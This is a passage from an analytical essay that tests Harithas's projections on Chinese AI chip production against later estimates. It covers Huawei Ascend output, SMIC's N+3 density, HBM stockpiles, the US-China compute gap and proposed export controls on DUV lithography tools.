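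SMIC could in theory have met the projection, but with little capacity left for phone processors if most of the chips were 910Cs. TD Cowen estimated that Huawei had 15,000 wafers a month, which also had to cover its phone processors. Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 AI wafers a month for 2025 would be enough only if many of the chips were 910Bs or the yield were above 20%.

SemiAnalysis itself later published lower numbers. In September 2025 it counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025, a total of 1.31 million, which is 31% below the figure Harithas used. Epoch AI also estimates 2025 production at 800,000.

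With the lower total, Huawei's share of the accelerators Harithas counts for China falls from 41% to about 33%. The US lead over Huawei's production rises from about 8:1 to 11:1. The correction supports his view that Huawei couldn't replace Nvidia in the short term.

### Where the dies and memory came from

Huawei ordered its TSMC-made Ascend dies through shell companies. Government officials told Allen that Huawei obtained more than 2 million of them, and SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean companies. The size of the stockpile suggests that a large share of all 910Cs had foreign parts, though a teardown can't show what that share was.

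The 1.31 million chips in SemiAnalysis's revised count contain roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Including the dies in 910Cs lost in packaging, Huawei would have used 2.4 to 2.8 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies could therefore have supplied the dies for every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in those two years. Huawei also used dies from SMIC, and SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC stockpile to last into 2026. Even so, Huawei's shipments are very weak evidence of how many good dies SMIC could make.

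SemiAnalysis believed SMIC was already making more dies than Huawei could use. It expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. At Allen's yield, that would take about 13,000 wafers a month, nearly all the capacity TD Cowen thought Huawei had for phone and AI chips combined. SemiAnalysis must be assuming a higher yield, more wafers or both. It also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions" of Ascend dies a month, but at 80 dies per wafer the maximum is 1.6 million, even if none fail.

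SemiAnalysis's argument about HBM is stronger. It estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. This is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks per chip. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to run out by the end of 2025. It expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

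Huawei has partly avoided that drop. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them with slower memory that is easier to obtain than HBM. It still considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production. Liang and Li's account of 15 chip designers competing for SMIC's wafers doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a designer with enough memory can still lack wafers.

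Harithas lists the 1.9 million chips under "Domestic production" in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. That label is misleading because, although Huawei designed the chips, their processor dies often came from Taiwan and their HBM came mostly from South Korea. Allen's figure for the TSMC dies probably came out after Harithas wrote this, so he may not have known how many Huawei had stockpiled. The label should fit better once those dies run out and Huawei depends on SMIC. But Epoch AI expects that even in 2026, about a third of Ascend chips will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and only 240,000 will use HBM made in China.

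## Has SMIC met the limit on scaling that he expected?

SMIC's record so far fits the limit Harithas described, which is more about how many chips China can make than how small their transistors are. The company has improved on its 2023 process without EUV, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Harithas's main prediction is about AI models that each need millions of chips, which he expects around 2030, so it is too early to test it fully.

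### His argument

*Securing the AGI Laurel* measures the US–China competition by computing power because Harithas thinks the export controls are ultimately about AI. He projects that the United States will have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025, with 13.3 million of them at AI labs and large cloud companies. His stated US lead of 9.5 million is the difference between the US total and the higher of his two totals for China, 4.8 million.

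He then argues that the test should be whether China can gather enough chips for at least one of its labs to match the leading American ones, not how national totals compare. The largest US training cluster he cites, xAI's in Memphis, had about 100,000 GPUs, the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI. He thinks China could already build a cluster that size and could probably follow US labs to 300,000–500,000 GPUs, or even a million. He therefore calls China's difficulty in getting beyond 7 nm and 5 nm "less decisive" in the near term, because a lab can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

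Harithas expects China's mix of smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia models and Huawei's own products to fall short in the long run. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and he cites experts who think a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. China would then need to manufacture chips on a huge scale. He had already used scale to judge export controls in *From Reaction to Strategy*, which is why he gave equipment priority over finished chips.

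The argument separates transistor size from volume too neatly, because using an older node also reduces the volume China can produce. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which Epoch AI puts at about 224 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly twice the density of SMIC's N+3. To make the same number of transistors, SMIC has to process about twice as much silicon, even before counting failed dies.

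### How far N+3 goes

SMIC's N+3 process reached customers in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones. Ahmad and Wagner calculated N+3's density from two standard circuit blocks, giving a simple logic gate 60% of the weight and a storage element 40%. They also estimated what SMIC's next two processes might achieve.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
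|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | In production, with some EUV |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | In production, without EUV |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8 | Estimate; about equal to TSMC's 5 nm process |
| SMIC N+5 | 163.6 | Estimate |

The height of SMIC's basic circuit blocks and the spacing of its gates are both 9.5% smaller than in N+2, so each block takes up about 18% less area. SMIC achieved this partly by using quadruple patterning on the tightest wiring layer, where TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning. It also placed the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor instead of to the side.

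The density hasn't brought matching speed or efficiency. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Kirin 9030 performs about as well as three-year-old Android flagships. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster at integer calculations than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nm. The label is defensible, since Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, also calls N+3 a scaled extension of the 7 nm process. But "stuck" leaves out a density gain of about 22% since N+2. SMIC would need roughly the same gain again to match TSMC's 5 nm.

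To reach the estimated density of N+4, SMIC would have to cut the height of its circuit blocks from 228 nm to 198 nm and use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect the two together to take longer and cost more than the move to N+3. They think N+5 would also require moving power wiring to the back of the wafer. On this evidence, SMIC gets less from each new DUV process for more work, rather than reaching a single point where progress stops.

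### Chinese lithography machines

Harithas relays a reported plan by Huawei to make 5 nm chips on its own EUV machine by 2026, but that plan appears to have slipped. The most advanced Chinese process that analysts have found in a product is still N+3. Epoch AI doubts that China's efforts to build advanced lithography machines will succeed before 2030. If it is right, there will be no volume production in 2027 either.

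Harithas gives a reason to doubt the schedule. Less than 1% of the energy from an EUV source reaches the wafer, so a prototype that produces the right light may still be far from a machine that can print wafers all day.

China may be closer to replacing imported DUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) write in the American Enterprise Institute report *The Lithography Loophole* that SMIC has been testing an immersion DUV tool designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm production, and possibly on 5 nm. They don't name its maker. If the tool is Chinese and works reliably, a ban on ASML's older machines would do less damage. But ASML still makes about 90% of the immersion DUV machines shipped worldwide, and a test is weak evidence of how many good wafers a tool can produce each day.

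### Huawei's way around the limit

Harithas warned that China might bypass the usual path from DUV to EUV. He pointed to electric cars, where Chinese companies took the lead without first mastering combustion engines. The alternatives he listed for chips included processors modeled on the brain, materials such as graphene, and AI algorithms that need less computing power. Huawei has instead put most of its effort into packaging.

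Under its 2026 roadmap, Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips twice between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the 970 to use N+4, which would add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the fourfold gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. The 950's smaller dies suit this approach because Huawei can add more of them later. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) similarly suggests that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

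From 2030, Huawei also plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint and shortens some of the wires between them, but a stack works only if both dies work. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work (0.7² = 0.49). At the same defect density, only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and about 1% of stacks. This helps explain why Huawei is starting with phone chips.

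This choice fits Harithas's prediction that China would invest where US controls were weak or absent. According to Epoch AI, the controls don't cover most of the tools that bond the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

But Huawei still trails Nvidia. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in 2028 on a much denser TSMC process, two years before Huawei does so in an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

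### The compute gap

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provides a check on Harithas's total. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022.

| Chips | Harithas's projection for end of 2025 | ChinaTalk's count | ChinaTalk's count in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 238,000 | 155,000 |
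| Nvidia H20 (Harithas includes the B20) | 1.9 million | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.9 million | 1.25 million | 701,000 |
| Total | 4.6 million | 3.0 million | 1.08 million |

Harithas's figure is higher in every row. Chip counts also don't reflect how slow most of the chips are. The average chip in ChinaTalk's count has little more than a third of an H100's speed. At the same conversion rates, Harithas's 4.6 million chips would equal about 1.9 million H100s.

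His total also leaves out several sources of compute. ChinaTalk adds 452,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, about 200,000 from other Chinese designers, and about 1 million that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. With some older legal purchases, this brings China to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including 1.8 million inside the country. The 90% range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The amount smuggled is especially uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

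A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much computing Chinese AI models need. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the article gets its figure from a calculated minimum of 558,000 by assuming that China uses only 20% of its total capacity. If the share were 40%, the same method would give 1.4 million.

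Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute it tracked worldwide at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100-equivalents, so these five US companies would have about 14 million, or five times everything available to China. The comparison is rough because Chinese companies rent some of that American capacity, but it suggests that Harithas's ratio of 3 to 1 was too low. He expected this when he noted that US chips were also faster.

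Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2, 2026, projects the gap between compute installed in the United States and compute available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, Washington lets China rent compute through US cloud companies. In another, Washington strictly enforces limits on rentals, smuggling and Nvidia sales.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
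|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Under strict enforcement, the growth of China's own production matters more by 2030 than any other factor, which supports Harithas's focus on manufacturing. Washington has already moved toward tighter limits on renting compute with a November 2026 Commerce Department rule, which *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses. Removing all rented compute would cut ChinaTalk's total by more than a third.

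### Can one Chinese lab gather enough chips?

Harithas's claim holds for a cluster the size of the one in Memphis, judged by peak speed alone. Huawei has made roughly 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, and by ChinaTalk's conversion, about 130,000 of them have the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

The larger clusters are harder to match because American GPUs have also become faster. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the compute of an H100, so 500,000 B200s equal 1.25 million H100s. That is more than two-thirds of the compute ChinaTalk counts inside China, which is owned by many companies that need it to serve their users. Huawei's 2026 output would add about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which makes such a cluster conceivable but would leave little compute for anyone else.

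Having the chips may not be enough either. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Smuggled Nvidia chips come without the company's support. The weakest step in Harithas's near-term argument is that he counts smuggled, modified and Huawei chips as if a lab could simply pool them.

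His claim that China doesn't need parity is better supported. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) describes Chinese models as close to the frontier despite much less compute. But it also reports that leading Chinese developers repeatedly name compute as a core constraint, and says that competing at scale will depend on a self-sufficient Chinese chip supply chain.

His long-run claim also looks plausible. The average Nvidia chip in 2026 is equivalent to about 3.9 H100s, so a model that needed 3 million of these chips would require nearly 12 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks Huawei might produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if Chinese memory production grows very quickly. It expects Huawei to produce only about 1 million in 2028 using Chinese memory alone. Memory is the tighter limit for now, but Epoch AI expects weak chip performance to matter more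 by 2028, and SMIC's process is a major cause of that weak performance.

### Should Washington restrict more tools?

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that DUV machines let China scale despite the EUV ban. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, and the authors expect China's machines to be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wants in 2026. They propose three changes:

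- **Restrict tools by what they can do.** Officials would set limits on measurable properties such as aperture and alignment accuracy, whatever node the buyer says it will make.
- **Refuse exports to the whole country by default.** A company could no longer buy a machine just because it wasn't on the Entity List.
- **Stop servicing the machines already in China.** These need specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it.

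The target of 1.6 million dies seems achievable, since it would take about 8,300 wafers a month at the 20% yield Allen reported for the 910B. But that many dies would make only 800,000 two-die chips. Each chip would be about half as fast as an H100, so together they would have less than 2% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output. The case for new controls therefore depends on what China could build over the next several years.

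Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting US leadership, and that Washington should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. SMIC's N+3 process fits this view, since SMIC developed it under controls meant to hold the company back but remains well behind TSMC.

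According to Rhodium Group, others, including Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang, think tighter controls would backfire by speeding up China's drive for self-reliance and wasting a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. But Rhodium Group also expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance if Washington settles on a middle course, so restraint might not preserve that dependence.

Like Fedasiuk and Torres, Harithas wants controls on equipment, parts and servicing. He criticizes blacklists because smuggling networks reappear under new names faster than officials can list them, and he proposes approving trusted buyers and shippers in advance instead. He doesn't call for a countrywide ban on DUV machines, but SMIC's licensing of N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong strengthens the case for one, because rules aimed only at SMIC wouldn't cover Hua Hong.

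Harithas is closer to Wessner on what controls can achieve. He writes that "eventually all walls are outflanked" and treats controls as half of a strategy, with US industrial policy and work with allies as the other half. The value of a delay depends on whether the first country to reach artificial general intelligence gains a lasting lead. Harithas says strategic planners believe that country will dominate for a century. If they are right, a few years' delay could decide the outcome. But if AI's effects build up gradually, China can use those years to catch up, and Wessner's call for investment becomes more important.

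The type of tool control also affects how soon any delay would begin. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC developed N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. A ban on new DUV sales would therefore slow SMIC's expansion but leave its current lines running, while an end to servicing could reduce their output.
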